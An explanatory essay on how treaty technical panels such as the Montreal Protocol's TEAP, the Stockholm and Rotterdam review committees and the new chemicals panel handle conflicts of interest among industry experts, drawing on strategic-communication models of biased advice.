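# Conflict-of-interest rules for industry experts on treaty technical panels

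## What treaty technical panels do and why their members' interests matter

A treaty technical panel is a standing group of experts that gives scientific or technical advice to the parties to a treaty, or to the members of an international body. The parties are the states and regional bodies, such as the European Union, that the treaty binds. Diplomats who meet for about a week each year cannot work out whether a new refrigerant is safe or whether strawberry nurseries can manage without a particular fumigant, so they ask experts. Many of these experts work for companies whose products the treaty restricts or companies that sell the replacements. Conflict-of-interest rules set the conditions under which a panel may use their knowledge.

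The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has one of the older arrangements of this kind. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the treaty's controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, and to convene expert panels to help. One panel covers atmospheric science and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers the chemicals and their possible replacements, so it is the closest to business. TEAP should have 18 to 22 members, according to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Five technical options committees of about 20 people each work under TEAP, covering foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and the fumigant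 methyl bromide.

### Two kinds of panel

Some panels summarise knowledge. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors assess research on climate change, its effects and possible responses. The IPCC's (2024) conflict of interest policy requires its reports to be neutral with respect to policy. No permit or ban depends directly on an IPCC report. A coal company may well care what the authors write about coal, but their reports affect it only through many later decisions by governments, investors and courts. The United Nations' scientific panel on artificial intelligence has a similar task.

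Other panels advise on one specific decision. The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. Its decision *SC-1/7* set up a review committee of 31 experts designated by governments. They prepare a risk profile and a risk management evaluation for a proposed chemical, and can then recommend that the parties list it for control. The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has a similar Chemical Review Committee. A report from such a committee can lead fairly directly to lower sales for a manufacturer.

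A panel's recommendation does not take effect automatically, because the parties make the final decision. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed at their eighth meeting that the insecticide carbosulfan met every requirement for listing, but did not list it until their twelfth.

TEAP writes a broad assessment every four years and evaluates individual requests in between. Its formal mandate is to present technical and economic information, and it may not recommend policy or judge national plans. In practice, though, if the legal test for an exemption is whether a feasible alternative exists, the experts who answer that technical question largely decide whether the exemption is granted.

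### From a request to a decision

One example is methyl bromide, a gas that farmers have used to clear soil of pests before planting and that damages the ozone layer. After the general phase-out, a party can still nominate a use as "critical" if it determines that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption. It must also determine that no available alternative is technically and economically feasible, acceptable for health and the environment, and suited to the crop. Canada made such a nomination in 2024 for strawberry runners, the young plants growers use to start new strawberry beds.

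A government sends its nomination to the Secretariat by 24 January. Suppliers already have a financial interest at this stage, because the tonnage in the nomination limits how much they can hope to sell. A panel member may also have helped shape the nomination, since members may advise governments on how to carry out the Protocol, provided they disclose advice on significant issues.

The methyl bromide committee then weighs the nomination against the criteria and publishes initial recommendations, normally in May. Those for Canada appeared in TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024). A member's employer has the most at stake at this step. The committee's finding on whether a substitute works for the crop determines whether the substitute's maker gains a market and the seller of methyl bromide loses one. Economic feasibility is especially delicate because it depends partly on the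 substitute's price, which is set by the company that sells it.

Such ties exist on the committee today. The Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*, a page of signed declarations, includes one by a consulting expert whose employer, Draslovka, makes three alternative fumigants and pays for the expert's participation. The expert advises on quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of traded goods. The tie would be directly relevant to any finding about alternatives for quarantine, but not to a request like Canada's, because the critical-use procedure does not cover those treatments.

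Only members and people whom the panel or its committees designate may see the drafts, so an employer could also gain if an employee who has access lets it know which way a recommendation leans before its competitors find out. The code of conduct forbids members to take advantage of such information, but an outsider would find a breach hard to detect.

In June or July the parties discuss the interim report in a working group, and the nominating government can respond to it. A company disappointed by the report can give its government new field trial results or cost figures, and the committee must then decide whether they change its recommendation. The committee writes its final recommendations for the parties' annual meeting. TEAP reviews the text and can attach comments, but it can change the text only to make editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs agree to. Governments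 therefore receive the wording of some twenty specialists largely unchanged, including any bias from an undetected interest.

The parties decide at the end of the year. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, they allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for 2025, minus any available stocks. Even the deduction has commercial consequences, because a dealer who holds old stock sells before a producer of new gas. The parties also wrote that "all parties should strive to respect the results" of the committee's work, which gives some idea of how much weight a recommendation carries. Canada committed to making no request for 2026.

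Little money is at stake in 2.85 tonnes of fumigant, but other decisions that follow from expert reports involve larger sums. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties, meeting in Kigali in November 2026, approved steam plasma arc as a technology for destroying several families of controlled chemicals. Under the Protocol, a party can subtract whatever it destroys with an approved technology from its calculated production, so approval gives the owners of a process a selling point that owners of unapproved processes lack.

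At the same meeting the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 for the fund that helps developing countries comply. TEAP prepares estimates that inform those negotiations. One co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, who also belongs to the task force on the fund, declares frequent consultancy work for the UN agencies that carry out projects under the Protocol. The declaration is public, as the rules require, and shows that employers and clients other than chemical companies can also have an interest in the panel's work.

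### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a current interest that could impair an expert's objectivity, or appear to, or that gives someone an unfair advantage. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* sets out the ozone parties' definition, which also covers the interests of a member's partner and dependants and uses the opinion of a reasonable person as its test. Even a completely impartial expert can create an unfair advantage if her employer sees a draft early.

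Bias has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. It is a strongly held view from which the expert does not stand to gain materially. An agronomist who has argued for twenty years that farmers never needed soil fumigation has a bias. If she also owns a patent on an alternative to fumigation, she has a conflict of interest. The IPCC distinguishes the two by whether the expert could make a "direct and material gain". A panel can offset bias by choosing members who disagree with one another, but that would not remove the agronomist's financial interest in her patent.

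Capture occurs when a body meant to serve the public regularly serves the firms it oversees. Evidence of capture must come from the body's record, so one member's shareholding cannot prove it. A panel with many company employees may avoid capture, while a panel of professors may be captured if all their data come from one manufacturer.

A declaration of interests is a form on which an expert lists jobs, payments, shares, patents and other relevant ties. Recusal is a member's full or partial withdrawal from a defined piece of the panel's work. For example, a refrigeration expert might sit out the discussion of one chemical and take part in everything else. An observer is a person or organisation that may attend meetings, and sometimes speak, without taking part in decisions. The Stockholm committee opens its meetings to observers. TEAP does not admit them, though anyone may offer it information.

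Policies also distinguish between actual, potential and apparent conflicts. The clearest definitions come from the OECD's (2003) guidelines for public officials. A chemist who works for a refrigerant maker has an actual conflict if she drafts the panel's passage on whether her employer's new product is safe, even if she writes it without bias. If she slanted it in the company's favour, the OECD would call that misconduct. A colleague from the same company who sits on the fire suppression committee, which is not reviewing any of the company's products, has a potential conflict. It would become actual if he moved to the work on refrigerants. A toxicologist on the panel has an apparent conflict if a newspaper reports that she owns shares in a fumigant company when in fact she sold them all before she joined. She no longer has the interest, but readers of the panel's report cannot know that until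 someone sets out the facts.

The labels vary between bodies and even within them. The OECD uses "apparent" in its guidelines but "perceived" in its training slides (OECD, 2026). The IPCC uses "potential" for circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question an expert's objectivity, which is close to what the OECD means by "apparent". The 2011 draft of the IPCC's policy, which the IPCC (2018) has posted, used "apparent" for such circumstances. The IPCC does not count interests that might arise in future, so a pending job application is an interest but the thought of applying one day is not. The man on the fire suppression committee would therefore have a potential conflict in the OECD's sense and quite possibly none in the IPCC's. The Stockholm Convention avoids the problem by asking its experts to declare any "real, potential or apparent" conflict.

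### Serving in a personal capacity

Experts on many panels serve "in a personal capacity". Under TEAP's terms of reference, members serve "on a personal basis", which means they accept no instructions from governments, industries or other organisations and do not represent them, whoever nominated them. A chemical company's employee, for example, does not speak for the company.

The promise to act as an individual gives a member grounds to refuse when a manager asks for a favourable sentence, and it gives a chair grounds to interrupt when a technical comment turns into a sales pitch. But it only deals with instructions, and an employer's interest can influence a member without any. A co-chair of the medical and chemicals committee is a senior manager at AGC, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. AGC is a Japanese manufacturer of several families of fluorinated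 chemicals, some of them controlled under the treaty. A member of the refrigeration committee develops new refrigerants for the American company Chemours, according to the declaration on the Ozone Secretariat's site. Nobody has to tell people in such posts which findings would help the firm. They draw the same salary during the panel's meetings and go back to the same colleagues afterwards. This doesn't show that either of them has slanted anything, but it does show why the promise cannot resolve the conflict of interest.

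A panel member's employer can also be a government. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* lists a co-chair who works full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The terms of reference bar only current representatives of a party, so the rule depends on a distinction between working for a government and representing it, which may be less clear in practice than on paper.

People close to the panel have long known that the formula has limits. UN staff wrote a background note for the negotiators of the Rotterdam Convention, UNEP/FAO's *Procedures and forms used to address matters such as conflict of interest* (2001). Drawing on information from TEAP's chair, they reported that the heads of the panel and its working groups stayed alert for experts who "might be tempted to represent their organizational interest". The same note calls TEAP's industry members "representatives from the industry",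 a role that the current terms rule out. In a draft of its *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005), TEAP extended its disclaimer to the companies and organisations that employ its members, which suggests that it saw a connection between those employers and its work.

Treaty bodies therefore add other rules. Membership rules determine whether a company employee may sit on the panel or only observe. Members must declare their interests, and someone has to judge which of these amount to conflicts. Under the Rotterdam Convention, for instance, the form passes through the expert's own government, which is primarily responsible for compliance. Recusal rules determine how far a conflicted member steps back and who can insist on it. Rules of evidence govern whether a panel may rely on a company's unpublished studies. Closely related rules cover confidential business information,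 which is data, such as formulas, sales or unpublished studies, that a company supplies on condition that the panel keeps it secret. Rules for interests that involve no money, such as a seat on the board of an advocacy group, are harder to write. Much of this is fairly new. When the UN staff behind the 2001 note asked at least thirteen international bodies for their forms and procedures on conflicts of interest, only the ozone treaty's secretariat, the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization had any to send.

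## What industry experts add and how their advice can mislead

A company that washes circuit boards with a solvent knows how clean the boards have to be, how many fail in use and what the cleaning line cost. Little of this appears in scientific journals. A university chemist can work out that another solvent ought to remove the same residue, but the engineers who run the line can better judge whether the boards would still work five years later. They also know what their employer plans to buy next, which can matter more to a regulator than a test result. Treaty bodies want this knowledge, but the employer gains or loses depending on how its engineers present it.

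### What user companies contributed on CFCs and halons

Industry information alone did not help much at first. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-depleting chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Both drew on industry surveys and interviews, and the Academy's study included a few industry experts. Rand put the largest cut achievable at any price at 25%, and the Academy at 50%. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone regime, says in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) that people who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical authority to rebut the industry's claims. Within 15 years of the Montreal Protocol, the world had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

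Different companies took part after 1987, and for different reasons. The Protocol had just imposed a 50% cut in CFCs, and the organisers of its technology panel recruited mainly from firms that used the chemicals, at first excluding the producers. User firms had no CFC sales to defend and urgently needed substitutes. Parson found that the panel's working groups, which had protection from antitrust law, could solve problems that even the largest firms could not solve alone. The groups repeatedly reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and their reports usually proved right or slightly too cautious.

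The details come largely from participants. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how AT&T announced in January 1988 a water-based way to clean electronics that worked as well as the CFC solvent. AT&T, Nortel and other companies then joined the US Environmental Protection Agency in a cooperative that developed soldering that needed no cleaning. Part of the idea came from engineers at Ford's São Paulo factory, who had made a flux from local plants that was less corrosive after heating than the usual pine-based one. In Thailand, members of the cooperative discovered that multinationals, including their own employers, used 80 or 90% of the solvent to make exports. Those companies could therefore pledge to stop using it there within a year of stopping at home.

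Halons, a group of fire-extinguishing gases, are perhaps the best example of what industry experts can add. One co-chair of the halon committee ran the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and the other chaired the committee that set American fire-protection standards for halon. Testing and training accounted for 90% of emissions, and the two men organised the research that allowed users to stop both. The parties ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended production of any other ozone-depleting chemical.

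Industry experts' knowledge of companies' plans also helped. Car makers announced jointly that they would adopt a new refrigerant, HFC-134a, before anyone produced it commercially, which gave chemical companies the confidence to invest. But HFC-134a belongs to a family of strong greenhouse gases, a drawback that an ozone panel had little reason to consider at the time. The parties agreed in 2016 to phase down these gases.

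Stephen Andersen co-chaired both TEAP and its solvents committee, so this account comes from people who were proud of their work. The companies it describes were also an unusual group, because the head of the UN Environment Programme wanted industry and military experts mainly from organisations that had already pledged to give up the chemicals. The ozone record is therefore good evidence for consulting companies that need a solution, but much weaker evidence for consulting companies that would rather not have the problem solved.

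Parson finds similar limits. The method worked when the problem was too hard for one firm to solve, when members had different interests and knew enough to catch each other's exaggerations, and when they had something to gain from a good answer. When participants thought they could block further controls, they produced technically weak reports. When a finding could determine whether a particular firm succeeded or failed, they withheld information. He contrasts the ozone panel with the IPCC's early assessments of ways to cut emissions, which had hardly any private-sector authors and which he found broad and technically uneven. The comparison is imperfect because few companies then faced climate rules strict enough to make them want help.

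### Slanting advice without lying

Some of what companies told governments about CFCs was wrong. Andersen and colleagues report that European aerosol makers denied that alternatives existed, although European aerosols sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the American ban. A regulator could have refuted that claim by checking those products. Misleading advice is harder to deal with when every statement in it is true.

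Suppose a manufacturer has tried a substitute at ten sites and gives the panel only the reports from the three where it failed. Each report is accurate, so a reviewer who checks the measurements will find nothing wrong. The evidence is still slanted because the other seven reports are missing, and the reviewer may not know they exist.

An expert can also slant advice through the choice of question. If a panel asks which gas could replace halon in a computer room, a halon engineer may truthfully reply that none performs as well. Experts from the ozone panel's solvents committee instead considered what the computers' owner stood to lose. They found that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment, and that the real risks were lost data and interrupted business, which companies could address by storing copies elsewhere. Estimates of what is "feasible" can be slanted in the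 same way, because they depend on whether the expert takes the present product, price and factory as given.

A company can also supply too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, a study of American rulemaking, Wagner (2010) uses "information capture" to mean control gained through the volume of information and the burden of dealing with it. Neither Congress nor the courts make participants filter what they submit, so a company is safest sending everything. Officials must then work through letters, memoranda and technical comments that only well-funded groups can afford to answer. A treaty panel is freer than an American agency to ignore submissions, and TEAP hears outsiders in person only if it thinks this necessary. But its members are volunteers with other jobs, so a few thousand pages could take up much of the time they have for the panel.

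An expert can also delay a decision without saying anything false. They can nearly always make a reasonable case for another season of field trials, and the existing product stays on sale in the meantime. The request may also be sincere. A panel can partly protect itself by asking the expert, before the trials begin, which result would change their mind.

### Capture and how to prove it

Capture goes well beyond one slanted submission. In the classic theory of capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A few producers may each gain millions from a rule that costs every consumer a few cents, so the producers organise and the consumers do not. Engstrom (2013) calls this kind of capture a structural problem, since some interests win systematically because they can organise more easily. The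 same imbalance affects who can afford to attend a technical panel. A chemical company will pay an expert's salary and air fare for a week of meetings, but consumers have no employer to do that for them.

Stigler's theory made capture easy to allege. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a New Rambler review of Carpenter and Moss's edited book on preventing capture (2013), reports their complaint that most people who allege capture never establish what caused it. Their stricter definition requires that regulation repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To show that a treaty panel had been captured, a critic would need a standard for the public interest, a series of recommendations that fall short of it, and evidence that companies caused the shortfall. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes could supply the standard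 for an American agency. The nearest equivalent for a panel would be the treaty and the parties' decisions.

By that test the early ozone panel does not look captured. The better evidence for this is that reductions it called feasible turned out to be feasible. According to Parson, critics accused it of timidity about as often as of boldness, but this proves little, because a body can annoy both sides and still be wrong. Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree, rejecting the older view that a body is either captured or free. One committee may therefore lean towards an industry while its neighbours do not. The main candidate for capture in the ozone regime is methyl bromide. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) blames farm interests and their governments for the delay.

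### A model of advice from an interested expert

Advice from an expert with a stake in the outcome is worth less the more her aims differ from the panel's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows this in a model where the expert knows the truth and the decision-maker cannot check it.

Suppose a panel must estimate what share of a chemical's present use has no working substitute. Before hearing any advice, the panel regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The panel wants its estimate to match the true share, while the expert, who works for the producer, wants the estimate to be higher than the true share by a fixed amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the figure it wants. If *b* is 0.1 and the true share is 0.4, the expert wants an estimate of 0.5. Economists call *b* the expert's bias, which panel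 rules would call a conflict of interest.

With *b* at 0.1, the expert cannot credibly give an exact figure, because she would add 0.1 if the panel believed her. A panel that expected this would subtract 0.1, and she would then add more. She can credibly give only a range, such as whether the share is below or above 0.3. The panel responds with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true share is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so she does not care which message she sends. She prefers 0.15 when the true share is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so she has no reason to misreport.

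The same reasoning gives the general rule, which Jain and Roy (2026) set out again in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. For the expert to be indifferent at every boundary, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest of *N* ranges has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, the largest possible number of messages is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. The panel's expected squared error is then

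1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the error that would remain with *N* equal ranges, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

| Gap *b* | Ranges the expert can credibly distinguish | Panel's expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | none (one range, 0–1) | 0.083 |

At a gap of 0.25, the expert doesn't help the panel, which would guess 0.5 and have an error of 0.083 with or without one. These are also the best possible results. The model always has another equilibrium in which the panel ignores the expert and the expert therefore says nothing useful.

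An academic with no stake in the answer and no access to the factory might make estimates with an expected squared error of 0.02. The panel should prefer her to the insider if the insider's gap is 0.1, and prefer the insider if it is 0.05. The two are equally good at a gap of about 0.063. Nobody can measure a real expert's *b* that precisely, so this calculation can't determine who should sit on a panel. But it shows why neither "always use the people who know most" nor "never use anyone with a stake" can be right in general.

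In this model, the insider does not even profit from her position. The panel allows for her interest, so its estimates are correct on average, and she too loses from the vagueness. Her employer would be better off if she could make the panel believe her.

### Adding a second expert

Adding a second expert with the same kind of interest, such as another producer of the same chemical, does not help if both know the same facts. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) analyzes two fully informed experts who speak in turn, each aware of the other. In one example, both want a figure that is too high, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. Consulting only the milder expert leaves the panel with an error of 0.008. If both experts' messages affect the decision, the error is at least 0.025, because the second expert's exaggeration also makes the first less precise. In practice, a second company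 may know different facts, and Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that their model leaves out this benefit.

Experts with opposed interests can do far better. Suppose a maker of substitutes, who wants a low estimate, speaks first, and the producer's expert, who has a gap of 0.1, replies. The panel accepts the first figure unless the second expert names one at least 0.2 higher, in which case it accepts hers. If the truth is 0.4, she wants 0.5. When the first expert says 0.4, she agrees, because the lowest figure she could replace it with is 0.6, which is no closer to 0.5. If he says 0.35 instead, she can object and get 0.55, which is better for her and worse for him, so he tells the truth. The method fails above 0.8, where her objection would require a share greater than 1, but the panel's expected squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.0007.

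What the panel learns depends on the size of each expert's gap and the order in which they speak. If each gap is one half or more, the panel learns nothing from either expert. With opposed gaps of one half and one third, the panel learns something only if the expert with the smaller gap speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), also lets the first expert answer the second, and this extended debate can reveal the whole truth.

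Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the effort needed to find evidence. In their model, nobody has the facts at the start, and the decision-maker can reward investigators only through the decision itself. An investigator working for both sides has little reason to search hard, because good evidence for one side would cancel out good evidence for the other. If each side instead has its own advocate, who is rewarded when that side wins, both advocates have reason to search.

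The ozone working groups had some of this opposition. Makers of alternatives wanted a fast transition, while user companies would bear the cost if it went too fast. However, TEAP's committees write their reports by consensus in private, so opponents could also agree on wording that suits them both. Reports must reflect minority views, which gives the parties some chance of seeing a disagreement, but only if a committee member still disagrees.

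### Checkable facts, reputation and repeated service

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can offer only her word, but a real engineer can bring test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with an older one, in which experts can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. The panel can then learn from silence, because a company with excellent results would publish them. It suspects a company that publishes nothing, so even one with middling results does better to show them. This works only if the panel knows that the results exist. If nobody knows that the manufacturer ran ten trials, it can leave seven unreported without raising suspicion.

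The model also assumes that the expert's stake stays fixed and that the panel knows its size, which is roughly what a declaration of interests is for. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager exaggerates more when demand forecasts are good, because she gains more from a bigger division. A panel member's stake could likewise grow when analysts predict a large market for her employer's product, even if her declaration stays the same. Jain and Roy also point to earlier models in which the decision-maker does better if the expert's bias stays uncertain or undisclosed, so full disclosure may not always help the panel.

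Concern for her reputation gives an expert a reason to be accurate now, so that people will believe her later. But Krishna and Morgan cite work by Ottaviani and Sørensen on experts who care only about being proved right. When these experts speak in turn, they may withhold what they know and repeat what earlier speakers said. A chair can reduce that risk by collecting written views before the discussion.

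Experts who serve repeatedly have more reason to tell the truth. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), an expert and a decision-maker meet repeatedly, and the expert tells the truth in return for a decision that leans slightly her way. If both are patient enough, the compromise is closer to the decision-maker's preferred figure than to the expert's. If those figures differ by 0.1, the panel would then be off by less than 0.05 each time, a squared error below 0.0025, compared with 0.031 for a single meeting. TEAP members serve terms of up to four years, which the parties can renew, so many of them have a future on the panel to protect. The incentive is weaker for a member who is about to retire or whose employer stands to gain or lose a great deal from a single decision.

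## Who may sit: exclusion, observer status and membership

Nobody can measure how far an expert's aims differ from a panel's, so membership rules rely on rough signs, such as the expert's employer, assets or nominating government. Any such rule will admit some people with a strong interest in the outcome and exclude others who would have been useful to the panel.

### Keeping an industry out

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, goes furthest. Article 5.3 obliges parties to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In guidelines agreed in 2008, the parties called the conflict between the industry's interests and public health policy "fundamental and irreconcilable". Under the guidelines, which also apply to state-owned companies, governments should deal with the tobacco industry only as far as regulation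 strictly requires. They should keep anyone who works for the industry, or to further its interests, off bodies that set tobacco policy and out of their delegations to the treaty's meetings and subsidiary bodies.

The guidelines are not binding, but the parties have strictly applied the principle behind them. They refused observer status to Interpol, the international police organisation, after it accepted money from Philip Morris International.

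In 2000 a committee of experts reported to WHO on internal papers that tobacco companies had released in American lawsuits. The companies had worked for years to weaken WHO's tobacco programme, in part through scientists and consultants who hid their ties. A ban on employees would have missed those consultants, so the guidelines also cover people who merely further the industry's interests, although this is much harder to establish than who pays someone's salary.

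The guidelines also ask governments to require tobacco companies to report their production, market share, revenue, and spending on marketing and lobbying. A company that loses its seat must therefore still supply facts by law, but it has no part in deciding what to conclude from them.

WHO applies a milder version to its own work. Under its 2016 Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, it refuses to engage with the tobacco and arms industries. It deals with other companies case by case, taking "particular caution" with those whose activities harm health. The director-general chooses the members of WHO's expert committees from standing lists of experts. Companies may speak at hearings and consultations and provide technical information.

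The framework is stricter about secondments, in which an employer lends staff to WHO. Universities, foundations and non-governmental organisations may lend people for up to two years, though not for managerial or sensitive posts. Companies may not lend staff at all, so a vaccine maker's engineer can brief WHO officials but cannot be seconded to WHO. WHO can also treat any organisation under heavy company influence as a company, to stop companies from lending staff through intermediaries such as foundations.

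### Banning a financial interest

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bans financial conflicts of interest in the treaty itself. The convention created the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews applications from would-be miners, known as contractors. States nominate the commission's members, and the Authority's Council, a body of 36 states, elects them. Article 163 forbids members to hold any financial interest in exploring or exploiting that seabed, and binds them to secrecy even after they leave.

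Who sits on the commission matters because its recommendation to approve an application is hard to reject. The Council must follow it unless two-thirds of the members voting object, including a majority in each of the Council's groups of states.

A geologist with shares in a mining contractor clearly cannot serve, but the rules are less clear about one who works for a contractor and owns no shares. Several states explore the seabed through public institutes. Germany's geological survey, for example, holds exploration contracts, and its scientists have served on the commission. Greenpeace and other critics have complained that members work for the organisations whose activities the commission oversees.

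The complaint depends on whether a salary is a "financial interest", which Article 163 leaves open. A civil servant's pay may not depend on any one contract, though her institute's research programme probably does. A broad reading of the term would disqualify her and a good share of the people who have worked on the deep seabed, since contractors pay for many of the expeditions. A narrow reading would keep their experience on the commission, but the ban would then have little effect on employees. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much harm such a weak ban does, because the commission normally meets in private.

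### Experts from governments, companies as observers

Under the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions on hazardous chemicals, an expert needs a government's nomination to sit on a review committee. The conference of the parties then appoints the members, with seats divided among the world's regions. Manufacturers and trade associations can attend as observers, submit data and speak when the chair allows it, but they take no part in the committee's decisions.

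According to a Rotterdam Convention document, negotiators noted in November 2000 that the interim review committee might also need conflict-of-interest rules, and they asked UN staff to draft a form and a procedure. The parties adopted these at their first conference in 2004, as decision RC-1/7. Experts must disclose business, government or financial interests that could call their objectivity into question. The parties to the Stockholm Convention adopted a similar procedure a year later.

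Compliance rests mainly with the expert's own government, which therefore vets its own candidate. This is a weakness because a government that wants to keep exporting a pesticide has little reason to object to an expert who wants the same. A government could also, in principle, designate someone from a company, since government-designated experts need not be government employees. Still, the Rotterdam committee has reached findings that exporters disliked, including that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria for listing. A handful of governments have blocked that listing at the parties' conferences since 2006, so in this case at least, commercial interests exerted their influence through the conference rather than the committee.

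Other bodies allow industry more involvement. A Convention on Biological Diversity procedure lets observers and non-governmental bodies nominate members of technical expert groups, who must act objectively whatever their affiliation. The ozone treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) admits company employees as full members. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, lets company scientists observe its evaluations but not take part in the conclusions.

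| Body | Who nominates | Who appoints | What an industry employee may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodies under the tobacco convention | Parties | Parties | Nothing, if parties follow the guidelines |
| Seabed commission | States | The Authority's Council | Sit, unless her job counts as a financial interest |
| Stockholm and Rotterdam review committees | Governments | Conference of the parties | Observe, speak and submit data; sit only if a government designates her |
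| Biodiversity convention's expert groups | Governments, observers and other bodies | The secretariat, with the scientific body's bureau | Sit, after a check for conflicts |
| New chemicals panel's expert committee | Governments | Plenary of member states | Unsettled |

### The dispute over the new chemicals panel

The last row of the table covers the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, which governments founded in June 2025 as a counterpart to the IPCC. Governments have argued since 2022 about how to seat industry. In a resolution that year, the UN Environment Assembly told negotiators to ensure that the panel could both address potential conflicts of interest and "safeguard commercially sensitive information" (quoted in Geneva Environment Network, *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, 2023). Campaigners took up the conflict-of-interest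 provision, and companies had an obvious interest in the confidentiality provision.

In November 2023, a month before negotiators met in Nairobi, 35 scientists warned about conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (Schäffer, Carney Almroth et al., 2023) reviews the tactics that companies use to manufacture doubt about harm. Andreas Schäffer compared letting polluters shape pollution rules to a fox guarding a henhouse and pointed out that WHO had restricted the tobacco industry. The paper's recommendations are milder than that comparison and do not amount to a ban on everyone who works in the industry. According to the press release, *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023), the scientists wanted strict provisions on conflicts, regular audits and as much transparency as possible. They also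 warned against confusing conflicts of interest with legitimate interests or biases.

The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's global federation, had made its case to the negotiators earlier that year in *Operating Principles Governing the Work of the Panel*. The submission cautioned against "excluding one affiliation and its unique expertise by default". ICCA wanted the panel to choose experts for their scientific rigour and proven expertise, regardless of employer, and to handle conflicts through a policy like those of the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES and the Montreal Protocol. These models differ in that company employees hold full seats under the Montreal Protocol, while companies as organisations can only observe at the other two. ICCA also asked for a full impact assessment of anything the panel might suggest, which would depend heavily on cost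 figures, many of which only its members have.

*Rethinking the science-policy interface for chemicals, waste, and pollution* (Allan, Borthakur and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed reply to ICCA. It rejects the assumption that industry is just another stakeholder. A farmers' union or a city government also has interests, but chemical companies produce much of the knowledge that the panel will need and keep much of it confidential. Their research may focus more on a product's benefits than on its long-term risks. They have little reason to study a chemical that nobody makes any more, even if it remains in buildings and soil. A panel could therefore get a distorted picture even from honest company scientists, because of the research their employers chose to fund.

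For this reason Allan and colleagues would grant observer status to industry, apply the conflict policy to all authors and publish every declaration. The panel could use company data only after publication, as with other literature. They would allow unpublished company knowledge only in the panel's search for emerging problems, for which trade associations could pool and anonymise their members' forecasts.

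Their proposal would still let stakeholders nominate experts, so an industry employee might become an author even though her company could only observe. Having teams write the text would then matter, because it would be harder to claim that one company had written it. IPBES faced that accusation in 2014, when its authors on pollinators included employees of two pesticide makers.

### What the drafts would allow

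The first full text, UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023), came from the negotiators' secretariat. Its rules cover the panel's leaders, authors, review editors and non-UN support staff. A committee of 14 would review their declarations: six members of the panel's Bureau, or governing board, six from its expert committee and two people with legal expertise. A Bureau nominee with a conflict that cannot be resolved would be ineligible.

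In exceptional circumstances, an author or other expert with an unresolvable conflict could stay if she made a "unique contribution" and the committee could keep the conflict from harming the report. The committee would have to publish the conflict and its reasons for letting her stay. This exception could become a main way for industry experts to take part, because a chemist at the only company that makes a substance will nearly always know something that nobody else does. How often it was used would depend largely on whether the committee first asked if the chemist could supply the same facts without being an author.

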